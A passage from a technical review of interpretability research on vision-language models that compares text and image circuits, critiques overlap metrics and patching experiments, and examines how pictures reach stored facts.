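The researchers divided each prompt into three parts. The data positions hold the image or the text that replaces it, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. The two circuits overlapped by 18% overall. They had almost no overlap at the data positions, but overlapped by 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position.

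None of these numbers is the percentage of a circuit's components that also belong to the other circuit. They are normalised scores based on intersection over union, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}$$

$J_{\text{random}}$ is the overlap between random circuits of the same two sizes. A normalised score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits.

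A worked example shows how much the sizes matter. Suppose the text circuit contains 7% of the components and the picture circuit 15%. Random circuits of these sizes would share 0.07 × 0.15, or about 1%, of all components, so

$$J_{\text{random}} = \frac{0.0105}{0.07 + 0.15 - 0.0105} \approx 0.05$$

A normalised score of 0.12 then corresponds to $J = 0.05 + 0.12 \times 0.95 \approx 0.164$. If $s$ is the share of all components that belong to both circuits, then

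$$\frac{s}{0.22 - s} = 0.164, \qquad s \approx 0.031$$

The picture circuit contains about 44% of the text circuit, compared with 15% by chance. Even if it contained all of the text circuit, the normalised score would only be about 0.44, because the picture circuit is much larger. With sizes of 5% for the text circuit and 13% for the picture circuit, the share is 48% and the highest possible score is 0.36.

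This is only an illustration, because the circuits' sizes at the query positions may differ from their overall sizes. If each circuit held 10% of the components there, a score of 0.12 would mean that 29% of each circuit's components were shared. At the generation position, where the score is 0.38, the circuits would share 92% of the smaller circuit's components if their sizes there matched their overall sizes, or 58% if each held 10% of the components. The phrase "largely disjoint" in the paper's abstract fairly describes the scores, but it could easily mislead readers about how many components the circuits share.

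The average may also hide a difference between heads and neurons. Because neurons far outnumber heads, Nikankin and colleagues compute the overlap separately for each and take the mean. A score of 0.12 could come from 0.24 for heads and zero for neurons.

The near-zero score at the data positions is the hardest to interpret. No word in a list corresponds to a particular image patch, so the comparison ignores position and counts a head or neuron if it matters at any data token. An image has many tokens, so the picture set could be much larger than the text set. If the picture set covered 90% of the model's heads and neurons and the text set covered 30%, the score would be only about 0.06 even with the whole text set inside the picture set.

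### Exchanging parts of the two circuits

Different sets of components can do the same job, so the researchers also tested whether parts of the circuits were interchangeable. For example, they ran the text version of a task with the text circuit's components at the data and generation positions and the picture circuit's components at the query positions. They ablated everything else and measured faithfulness, then did the reverse for the picture version. The swap changes only which components are not ablated, and no activations are copied from one prompt to the other.

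Swapping the query or generation parts made little difference to faithfulness, but swapping the data parts lowered it to about the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses functionally equivalent components to read the question and produce the answer in both versions, and that the versions differ mainly in how the model processes the data.

The conclusion about the data is plausible, since picking out bananas in an image and picking out the word "banana" in a list are different problems. But the successful exchanges could mean either that different components do the same work, as the researchers propose, or that the components both circuits share account for most of the performance and the rest add little. The exchange would succeed either way, because it leaves the shared components running. The random baseline doesn't separate the two explanations,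 because random components would replace the shared ones too. Repeating the exchange with the shared components ablated would show whether the others can perform the task alone.

### How much would two text versions overlap?

Two text versions of the same task might also have little overlap, so the low overlap between picture and text may not be specific to images. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 text models the same additions and subtractions as numerals and as words in English, Spanish and Italian. For each format, they used attribution patching to select the top 1% of MLP neurons.

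The intersection over union between the numeral circuit and the word circuits averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 expected by chance. Normalised in the same way as the picture scores, these values become roughly 0.14, 0.07 and 0.06. Writing "44 + 22" as "forty-four plus twenty-two" therefore gives about as low a score as switching from text to pictures does at the query positions.

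The comparison isn't exact because de Varda and colleagues left out attention heads and fixed the circuit size at 1%. Their models were also much less accurate with words, with a median of 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English and 6.8% for Italian. In English, models with more overlap tended to be more accurate (r = 0.75 across the 13 models), so low overlap may partly reflect failure at the task. The same could be true for pictures, which one could test by checking whether a VLM engages its text circuit more strongly on the pictures it gets right.

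*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Kisako and colleagues found similar arithmetic circuits for numerals and number words in five text models, four of which de Varda and colleagues also tested. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the units compared. Kisako and colleagues treat a whole MLP layer as one unit and compare the connections between units. Two versions of a sum that use different neurons in the same MLP could have the same circuit by this measure, whereas a neuron-by-neuron comparison would find no overlap. Nikankin and colleagues count single neurons, which makes low overlap more likely.

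How much of the circuit is shared also depends on what the picture shows. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that find relevant evidence in a long document made up of text and images. They scored each head by how much attention the question gave to the evidence, minus the attention an uninformative question gave it, and kept the top 5%. In six VLMs, an average of 51% of the heads for finding a sentence were also among the heads for finding an image. When the image was a picture of the sentence, the share rose to 79%. Which heads are used seems to depend more on the kind of content than on whether it arrives through the image encoder.

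To make these results comparable, the table gives each as the share of one set that also belongs to the other. When the two sets are the same size, this share is $2J/(1+J)$.

| Comparison | Units | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures, query positions (Nikankin and colleagues) | Heads and neurons | 44%, in the illustration above | 15% |
| Numerals and English words (de Varda and colleagues) | Neurons | 25% | 1% |
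| Numerals and Italian words (de Varda and colleagues) | Neurons | 13% | 1% |
| Finding text and finding images (Li and colleagues) | Heads | 51% | 5% |
| Finding text and finding pictures of text (Li and colleagues) | Heads | 79% | 5% |
| Finding text in short and in long documents (Li and colleagues) | Heads | 71% | 5% |
| Finding images in short and in long documents (Li and colleagues) | Heads | 60% | 5% |

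In the last two rows, only the length of the document changes, from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, yet 29% to 40% of the heads differ. A different measure can also produce a much higher figure. Cui and colleagues found 74.5% between a VLM and a text model by counting units active while both models processed written solutions.

Some disagreement comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that gradient-based searches can find significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution, and that different sentence templates for one task activate different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran a search for one task 330 times, with varied settings, in GPT-2 small, an early text model. Of the 464 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only seven appeared in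 more than 80% of the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits for a task in the same model still vary less than random circuits of equal size, so they aren't mere noise.

Nikankin and colleagues normalise their scores against random circuits, which sets a floor, but they also need a ceiling. They could get one by splitting the text prompts in half, finding a circuit for each half and comparing the two. Those circuits might score well below 1, even though both come from text. Comparing circuits for two wordings of the text version could give a second ceiling. Without these figures, we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.12 and 1 comes from the images.

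Two picture tasks can also use different routes. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the last token receives information directly from image tokens when the model recognises an object, but from text tokens when it judges a spatial relation. When the model locates an object, the route depends on which dataset the images come from. A separate route for one set of pictures is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate system for vision.

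### Did image training build the picture circuit?

Gemma-3 and Qwen2-VL both have separate circuits for text and pictures. Qwen2-VL's language model began as a text-only model, but Gemma-3's was trained on images from the start, so the separation doesn't depend on adding vision after text-only training.

Researchers could test whether image training had to change Qwen2-VL's picture circuit by restoring the weights of its base model, Qwen2-7B, only in the components that are in the picture circuit but not the text circuit. If accuracy on pictures did not drop, those components would not have needed new weights.

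Li and colleagues ranked the attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and its base model, Qwen3-8B, by how well each head found evidence in text. Of the VLM's top 58 heads, 46 were also among the top heads in the text model, compared with about three expected by chance. They conclude that these heads come from the earlier training, not from the adaptation to images.

That is a reasonable conclusion for finding text. The evidence is less direct for images, since the test used text questions and about half the heads that find images aren't among the heads that find text. A head in the same place may also have different weights. The twelve heads that entered the top 5% may not be new either, since a small change in score can be enough to move a head into that group. A useful next step would be to check how many of the image heads already found evidence in text in the base model, perhaps with kinds of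 text that the original test didn't include.

### Later activations in earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also tested one explanation for the accuracy gap. They compared each image token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer and found that they grow more similar in deeper layers. By the time the similarity is high, the model has already moved much of the image information to the question and the last token, so they reasoned that the image tokens become text-like too late.

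They therefore used a technique called back-patching. They ran the model on the picture, saved the image tokens' activations from a later layer, and ran it again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer. For sentiment in Qwen2-VL, they moved activations from around layer 15 to around layer 5. The layers in between process the image tokens a second time, and the model can use the more processed version when it handles the question.

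Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closes about 32% of the gap with text. Without Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment, the other 14 gains average about 3.7 points. Factual recall gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, the three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points.

The technique changes no weights, so it shows that the existing components can do more with pictures than they normally do. Some of the gap must therefore come from how and when information reaches those components, rather than from missing circuitry. This conclusion covers only the VLM's current weights, which image training may already have changed.

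The gains are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best one. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose it. With only 245 sentiment pictures, a gain of a point or two could come from choosing a combination that scored well by chance. The VQAv2 gains are harder to dismiss because the sample is much larger.

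It is also uncertain whether text-likeness explains the improvement. Back-patching gives the tokens extra processing, which might help even if they became no more like text. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the text versions and found smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases. But accuracy on the text versions has less room to improve. Qwen2-VL already gets 99.2% of the written arithmetic right, so it could gain at most 0.8 points there, while its picture score could rise by more than 32. A fairer control would use harder text tasks with the same starting accuracy as the picture tasks.

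Repeating the back-patching several times lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, so more processing isn't always better. But one extra pass could still help by combining information from different parts of the image, and the resemblance to text could be a side effect. Similarity at the same layer is also a limited measure, because image tokens can resemble text from deeper layers long before they resemble text from their own layer.

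### A task learned from text, applied to a picture

When a language model reads a few worked examples, such as "Gray Wolf: Canis lupus", it has to work out that the task is to give the Latin name. Earlier research on text models found that an activation near the end of the prompt, called a task vector, summarises the task, and that inserting this vector into another prompt can make the model perform that task. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) tested whether a task vector made from text also works on pictures.

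The researchers used six tasks, including naming a country's capital, an animal's young and a food's colour. A model read five text examples of a task, and the researchers saved its activation at the separator just before an answer. They then gave the model only a picture and inserted the saved activation at the matching position and layer. The models almost never gave the required answer from the picture alone, but often did with the activation inserted.

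For two of the VLMs, Luo and colleagues also took the vector from the text-only base model. All scores are percentages averaged over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

| VLM | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from the VLM | Vector from its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (base: Vicuna) | 18 | 32 | 37 |
| Idefics2 (base: Mistral) | 18 | 51 | 52 |
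| Mantis-Fuyu (no text-only base) | 9 | 31 | – |

The last column provides evidence that the circuit comparison lacks. Vicuna's weights predate LLaVA's image training, so image training can't have built the computation that turns five text examples into a task vector. LLaVA's later layers can still apply that vector to a picture. Each vision-language model's vectors are also very similar to those of its base language model, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, while mismatched pairs average 0.58.

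The experiment's results are also less likely than the back-patching results to reflect a lucky choice of layer, since Luo and colleagues chose the layer on 30 examples per task and tested on 100 others. But success varied by task, and on naming an animal's young, LLaVA with its own vector scored 18%, no better than always giving the most common answer.

The vector supplies only the task. To answer "calf" for a photograph of a dolphin, LLaVA must still recognise the dolphin, and the experiment doesn't show whether old or new components do that. It also doesn't show that the components that act on the vector have kept their base weights. The experiment is strong evidence that the two models represent a task in compatible ways, but weaker evidence that they use the same circuit to carry it out.

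Picture and text examples of the same task lead to similar vectors. In Idefics2, Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the separator token and found words such as "currency" and "species" in the middle layers for both kinds of example. The vectors at this token group by task, while those at the example tokens remain separated into text and images. This fits the swap test, in which the processing of pictures and text differs at the data tokens and becomes interchangeable afterwards.

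Mantis-Fuyu, which comes from a model trained on text and images together, can also apply a task vector from text examples to pictures. So a model can share task vectors between text and pictures without first being trained on text alone. Gemma-3 has separate circuits for the two even though it wasn't adapted to images after learning text.

### Where visual and textual features meet

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, followed individual images through Gemma-3-4B, a smaller relative of the Gemma-3 above. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take an MLP's input and predict its *output*:

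$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the 48 largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. With a transcoder in place of every MLP, the researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. They hold the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for one prompt. Feature $s$ then contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, which is its activation times a fixed weight, and contributions from different features are summed. People label each feature by looking at the images and texts that activate it most, then group similar features into a readable circuit.

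For a picture of Mars, the circuit runs from general visual features for planets to more specific ones, then to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's output changed to Earth. Across their examples, features that combine visual and textual meaning appear only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier features mostly respond to either images or text.

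In an example from the appendix, however, image tokens from a picture of a simple addition activated features for numerals in the lower layers, so pictures of simple content may begin to share features with text in earlier layers than pictures of planets do. The transcoders may also partly explain why the sharing appears so late. Yang and colleagues often saw several near-duplicate visual features active at once. If a transcoder has one feature for pictures of a thing and another for its name, the two will look separate even if later layers treat them alike.

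Arithmetic provides some evidence for new circuitry and some for shared circuitry. When the model sees a picture of "1 + 2", its middle layers contain visual features for the numeral 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the sum in visual features, which text training alone would be unlikely to produce. But they also found a group of features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and suggest that these do the addition in the same way as for text. If so, the model only has to get the numbers from the image and pass them to circuitry it also uses for text.

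They acknowledge that they have trouble distinguishing features that perform a calculation from features that represent its result. A visual feature for "3" could help perform the addition, or it could become active after other components have done it. Ablating the visual features and the operation features separately, over many sums, would help show which is true. Even a clear answer would not show where the features came from, because Gemma-3 has no text-only base model in which to look for them.

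In a final example, Gemma-3-4B is shown a hand with six fingers and answers five. Yang and colleagues found a path from visual features of a hand, through features for the number five, to the answer. The model has features for groups of three objects, so it has at least some machinery for visual counting, but they found no feature for six in this circuit. They suspect that the image encoder never represented the extra finger clearly, or that the strong association between hands and five overrode it.

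## Does a picture reach stored knowledge by the same route as a name?

A vision-language model can answer "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" from the name, or "In which country is this tower?" from a photograph. Both questions need the same fact, and if the model learned it from text, its weights stored it before any image training. But the model may reach that fact by a different route when it starts from the photograph.

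### From a name to a fact

Earlier research, summarized in *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), found that text models recall facts in two steps. Suppose a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. In the early layers, MLPs at the name's tokens add information about the thing named, so the vector at "Tower" might carry "Paris", "France" and "iron". In the middle and late layers, attention heads at the last position copy the piece needed to answer the question, here "France".

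The MLPs in the early layers can add what they store about a subject only if the model has already identified it, because each token passes through each layer once. If a vector doesn't come to represent the Eiffel Tower until layer 20, the MLPs in the first ten layers have already run. The model identifies the tower almost at once from its written name, but may take longer from a photograph.

Text models have a similar problem with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?", where they must first work out who the inventor was. According to research cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later layers often fail to use this intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it. So when a model recognises a picture but can't recall a fact about what it shows, the cause may be this existing difficulty with two-step questions rather than a new problem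 with vision.

### How much worse is recall from pictures?

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built a dataset of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two questions about each subject. They first asked each vision language model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the pictures it named correctly. Then they asked it each question twice, once with the picture and once with the name alone.

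| VLM | Subjects recognised | Correct from the picture | Correct from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

The models use the same weights for both versions of the question, so forgetting can't explain the gap. They still have these facts but fail to produce them for a subject they can name. When asked for the subject's spouse or parent, a common mistake is to give the subject's own name, as if the model had stopped after identifying the subject.

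The size of the gap is less certain. Each model answered questions about a different set of subjects, and some pictures contain clues to the answer, such as a French national team shirt when the question is about the player's language. These clues would make the gap look smaller than it is.

In newer models, failed recognition may matter more. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) attributes an average of 76.3% of wrong answers to it across four VLMs that reason in writing before they answer. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that some errors arose before the model recognised the subject and others after. For the later errors, they kept the picture but named the subject in the question, to separate facts the model lacked from facts it couldn't reach. They also trained probes on the model's internal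 vectors to predict, before it answered, where it would fail. The vectors carried useful information about whether the model would recognise the subject and answer correctly, but only a weak signal for telling facts it lacked from facts it couldn't reach.

### Comparing the picture's route with the base model's

Venhoff and colleagues compared VLMs with text-only models. GPT-4.1 wrote 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia, and each VLM answered them until it had correctly identified the subjects of 1,000. The text-only model got the same questions with the subject's name instead of the picture. They then repeated the test with a prompt that asked for written reasoning before the answer.

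| VLM | Text model, from the name | VLM, from the picture | Text model, with reasoning | VLM, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Of the 14 VLMs they tested, 11 did worse from pictures. Some of those differences, such as two points on 1,000 questions, could easily be chance, but the LLaVA models' losses are much too large for that. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' test, this one compares models with different weights, so any knowledge that image training erased also counts towards the gap.

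Venhoff and colleagues traced the route by adding noise to the tokens that identify the subject and using gradients to estimate how much each attention or MLP sublayer contributed to the answer. The text models relied on early layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. In the three LLaVA models they examined, only the middle-to-late layers at the last position were active. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B used both sites, and Gemma-3-12B saw images from the start of its training.

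Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to reuse existing circuitry, since a picture engages the same two sites as a name does in its base model. But each site is a whole sublayer, which is a coarse unit. Nikankin and colleagues compared single neurons and attention heads in the older Qwen2-VL and found almost no overlap between those used for pictures and those used for text at the data positions.

Image training may also have changed what those sublayers do. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the small gap to Qwen2.5-VL's training on more than 4 trillion tokens. That training could have led the encoder and connector to produce image tokens that the old layers can use (reuse), or it could have adjusted the early layers to suit the image tokens (retuning). Restoring the base weights in the early layers would help distinguish the two.

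### Giving a VLM the base model's facts

For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the text model answered correctly and the VLM answered wrongly. They ran the text model on the name, saved its early MLP outputs at the name, and inserted them into the VLM while it processed the picture. A photograph has no token for "Eiffel Tower", so they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion would shift the VLM most towards the text model's answer.

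On average this corrected 35% of the answers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching, which moves the image tokens' later activations into earlier layers, corrected 13%.

The experiment is good evidence that the VLM's later layers can still use facts in the form a text model supplies. It doesn't show that the VLM would have looked up "France" itself if it had recognised the tower sooner, because the inserted outputs may already contain "France". The comparison with random positions also favours the main method, because that method chose its position using the text model's answer as the target. A fairer control would insert outputs from the text model's *later* MLPs at a position chosen by an equally thorough search.

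The outputs for the two LLaVA-1.5 models came from Llama-2-chat, but LLaVA-1.5's base model is Vicuna. Only LLaVA-MORE was tested against its actual base model.

### Is late recognition the problem?

Cohen and colleagues measured the layer at which LLaVA models stop depending on the image tokens to name a subject. They ran a model on one photograph and, at a chosen layer, replaced all the image tokens with those from another photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly named the new subject if they made the swap before about layer 20 of 32. The corresponding layer was 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and 24 with CLIP. When the two subjects were of different kinds, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the new subject every time for swaps up to layer 14.

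Image tokens can hold enough information to identify the subject before the late turning point. In a second experiment, the researchers held the image tokens constant from an early layer until layer 20, while the question's tokens changed as usual. Even with the image tokens held constant from the start, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of its subjects with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. For those subjects, the encoder and connector had already supplied enough to identify them.

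If late recognition causes the recall gap, the gap should shrink for subjects that the model can identify early. Cohen and colleagues split the subjects to check:

| LLaVA-MORE version | Identified | Correct from the picture | Correct from the name | Picture score as a share of name score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 26.0% | 44.2% | 59% |
| CLIP | Late | 19.2% | 34.7% | 55% |
| SigLIP | Early | 23.4% | 41.7% | 56% |
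| SigLIP | Late | 16.8% | 33.8% | 50% |

In percentage points, the gap is slightly larger for subjects the model identifies early. As a share of what it knows from the name, the model does a little better on those subjects. By either measure, early identification in the image tokens helps far less than we would expect if the problem were simply that identification happens too late.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity of the pictured thing is present early but doesn't reach the question's tokens in time. Venhoff and colleagues found evidence for this by training linear probes to identify which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed, using only the vectors at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, while in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B they did well throughout. The probes show when the information reaches the question's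 tokens, which may be later than when the model recognises the picture.

The information might also arrive in the wrong form. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that, in text models, a vector that leads the model to *write* a name may be unsuitable for looking up facts about it. An image token could have the same problem. It might carry enough information for LLaVA to write "Eiffel Tower" but be too unlike the vector that normally triggers "France". The weak results from back-patching fit this explanation, since moving a vector to an earlier layer makes it available sooner but doesn't change its form. But this evidence is thin, because the researchers used only one choice of layers for each model.

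Reasoning in writing should solve both problems. Once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", the name passes through every layer as ordinary text. Pixtral-12B improved enough to overtake its base model, and LLaVA-1.5-13B halved its gap. But LLaVA-MORE, which had the largest gap, gained five points, the same as its base model, and stayed 18 points behind. Late arrival can't fully explain that gap unless LLaVA-MORE often failed to write the name down. Reasoning also added 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had hardly any gap to close, so the gains don't reliably measure the problem.

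### Through the question or straight to the answer

The model could look up "France" at the image tokens, at words such as "this tower", or at the last position, where it produces the answer. The last position is the worst of these if the tower's identity doesn't arrive there until layer 20, because few MLPs remain to retrieve the country.

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to trace the route in LLaVA-7B. They showed the model a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" Then they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" and restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought "Seattle" back. MLP layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects, compared with layers 4 to 7 in a text-only test of Vicuna. They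 concluded that VLMs retrieve facts from earlier layers than text models do.

This seems to contradict *Too Late to Recall*, which found no early site in LLaVA models, but Basu and colleagues changed only the words, not the picture. Restoring the early layers may have removed "Taj Mahal" before the model could use it. If so, the result is weak evidence about where the model uses the picture to retrieve a fact. They changed the words because adding noise to hundreds of image tokens made it hard to find any important layers. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the image tokens, so they may have missed an early site in LLaVA, though they found one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B with the same method.

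Basu and colleagues also found that a small group of image tokens, roughly the last 36, supplies most of what passes from the picture to the question in the first attention layer. They measured how much these tokens add to the question's vectors, which doesn't establish that the addition identifies the building.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports a more direct test. The test runs Qwen3-VL-4B on one picture but replaces the vectors at the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from a run on another picture. If the answer still matches the first picture, the last position must be getting its information from the image tokens.

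| Task, with natural photographs | Answers that follow the image tokens | Answers that follow the question's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Saying where one object is relative to another | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Saying where an object is in the picture | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the question's tokens matter for naming objects too, though rewording the question did not.

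A model can also switch routes. When the researchers replaced the photograph with noise but kept the question's vectors from the original run, Qwen3-VL-4B still named 82% of the objects. The question's tokens hold the object's identity, even though the model normally answers from the image tokens. Accuracy also didn't fall when the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the image, so the lack of a loss after blocking a route doesn't show that the model wasn't using it.

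LLaVA-1.5-7B behaves differently, which matters because much of the evidence for late arrival comes from LLaVA. Blocking attention from the question to the image reduced its accuracy at naming simple shapes from 100% to 24.5%, about the score it gets with no image. The same block did not reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy. LLaVA apparently needs the question tokens to attend to the image, even though the swapping test suggests that it, too, reads objects directly from the image tokens.

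None of these tasks requires a stored fact, so they don't show where a VLM retrieves "France". They also don't test the base model. The direct route has no obvious counterpart when a model reads a written question, but the heads that copy an object's identity from image tokens could be the same ones that copy an attribute from a name. Those heads would have to be compared to tell whether images use a separate route, but *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* compares groups of tokens instead.

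### When the picture contradicts memory

When Gemma-3-4B answered "five" for a six-fingered hand, memory may have overridden the picture. Pictures also often override memory. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models were right at least 91% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones, because they often gave the colour they saw. They did this even though the question named the object, which made the usual route from a name to a fact available.

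To see how the models ever resist the picture, the researchers kept the recoloured image and changed the question between "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" They used only images for which a model answered both correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They then copied activations at the last position from one run to the other and measured the effect with

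$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". The source is the run that supplies the activation, and the target is the run that receives it. A score of 1 means that one activation was enough to reproduce the other run's preference, and 0 means that it had no effect.

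Patching the whole residual stream showed that the models resolve the conflict in the second half of the network. Information that produces the visible colour takes effect 3 to 19 layers before information that produces the remembered colour. Patching single heads identified 8 to 24 heads in each model that promote the chosen answer, or 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads. The paper's figure of 2.5% to 4.8% also includes heads that work against the chosen answer, and ablating those had much less effect.

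The table shows how often answers changed when the researchers ablated the promoting heads. As a check, they also found the heads by changing the picture's colour and keeping the question the same, and the last column shows the results for those heads.

| VLM | Heads found by changing the question: remembered / visible answers changed | Heads found by changing the picture: remembered / visible answers changed |
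|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default and need a few special heads to answer from memory. The first set of results supports this. But in the check, the heads found by changing the picture matter for visible answers and hardly at all for remembered ones in three of the five models. So reading the colour from the picture also seems to depend on particular heads, though less heavily than answering from memory does.

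The heads in the first set may carry the instruction to use stored knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Without them, a model might fail to act on the word "usually" and answer as if the question were about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast mixes the two. Some late heads write colour words directly into the residual stream, but most of the important ones don't. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads also attend less to the image when the question says "usually", while in PaliGemma their attention barely shifts.

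The heads aren't specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search with pictures such as a snowplow clearing sand and found most of the same heads. Ablating the heads from this search changed 38% to 59% of remembered answers and 4% to 14% of visible ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference in LLaVA-NeXT could be due to chance.

MLPs mattered less than heads in all five models, although ablating three late MLP layers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B still changed 74% of remembered answers. MLPs may still store many of the facts, because the ablations affected only the last position. If a VLM recalls facts as a text model does, the MLPs that add "red" work earlier, at the word "strawberry". *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that in LLaVA-NeXT, MLP blocks often favour stored knowledge while attention blocks tend to favour the picture. That result is an average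 over whole blocks, so a few attention heads could still favour stored knowledge.

The heads that let stored knowledge override the picture could therefore be the ones that carry "red" from the name to the answer in a text model. They are in the right part of the network, but Lietzow and colleagues didn't test the base models. One test would be to ablate the same 21 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and ask it the same question about strawberries without a picture. If it stopped answering "red", that would be good evidence that those heads already carried the color to the answer before the model was trained on images.

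## Which internal features does training on images change?

Lietzow and colleagues studied only finished VLMs, whereas model diffing compares a VLM with its base model. Researchers describe both models' internals in the same terms, list the differences, and then check which ones matter for seeing.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaVA-MORE in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looking for features that represent spatial relations such as "above" and "behind". Much the same team then extended the method, under the name MMDiff, to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026).

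### Following one dictionary from the base model to the VLM

If researchers train a separate SAE from scratch on each model, the two dictionaries are hard to compare, because feature 15,870 in one has no connection to feature 15,870 in the other. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, presented as preliminary work, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning the first dictionary to produce the second.

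For LLaVA-MORE, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take SAEs that other researchers had trained on the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. There is one for each of the 32 layers, with about 32,000 features in each, so over a million features in all. At each token, an SAE may use only 50 of them.
2. Run LLaVA-MORE on 50,000 pairs of images and questions from VQAv2 and save its activations.
3. Continue training each SAE on those activations. Feature 15,870 in layer 7 should still be the descendant of the old feature 15,870.
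4. Compare each feature's direction before and after:

$$c_f = \cos\left(v_f^{\text{base}},\, v_f^{\text{VLM}}\right)$$

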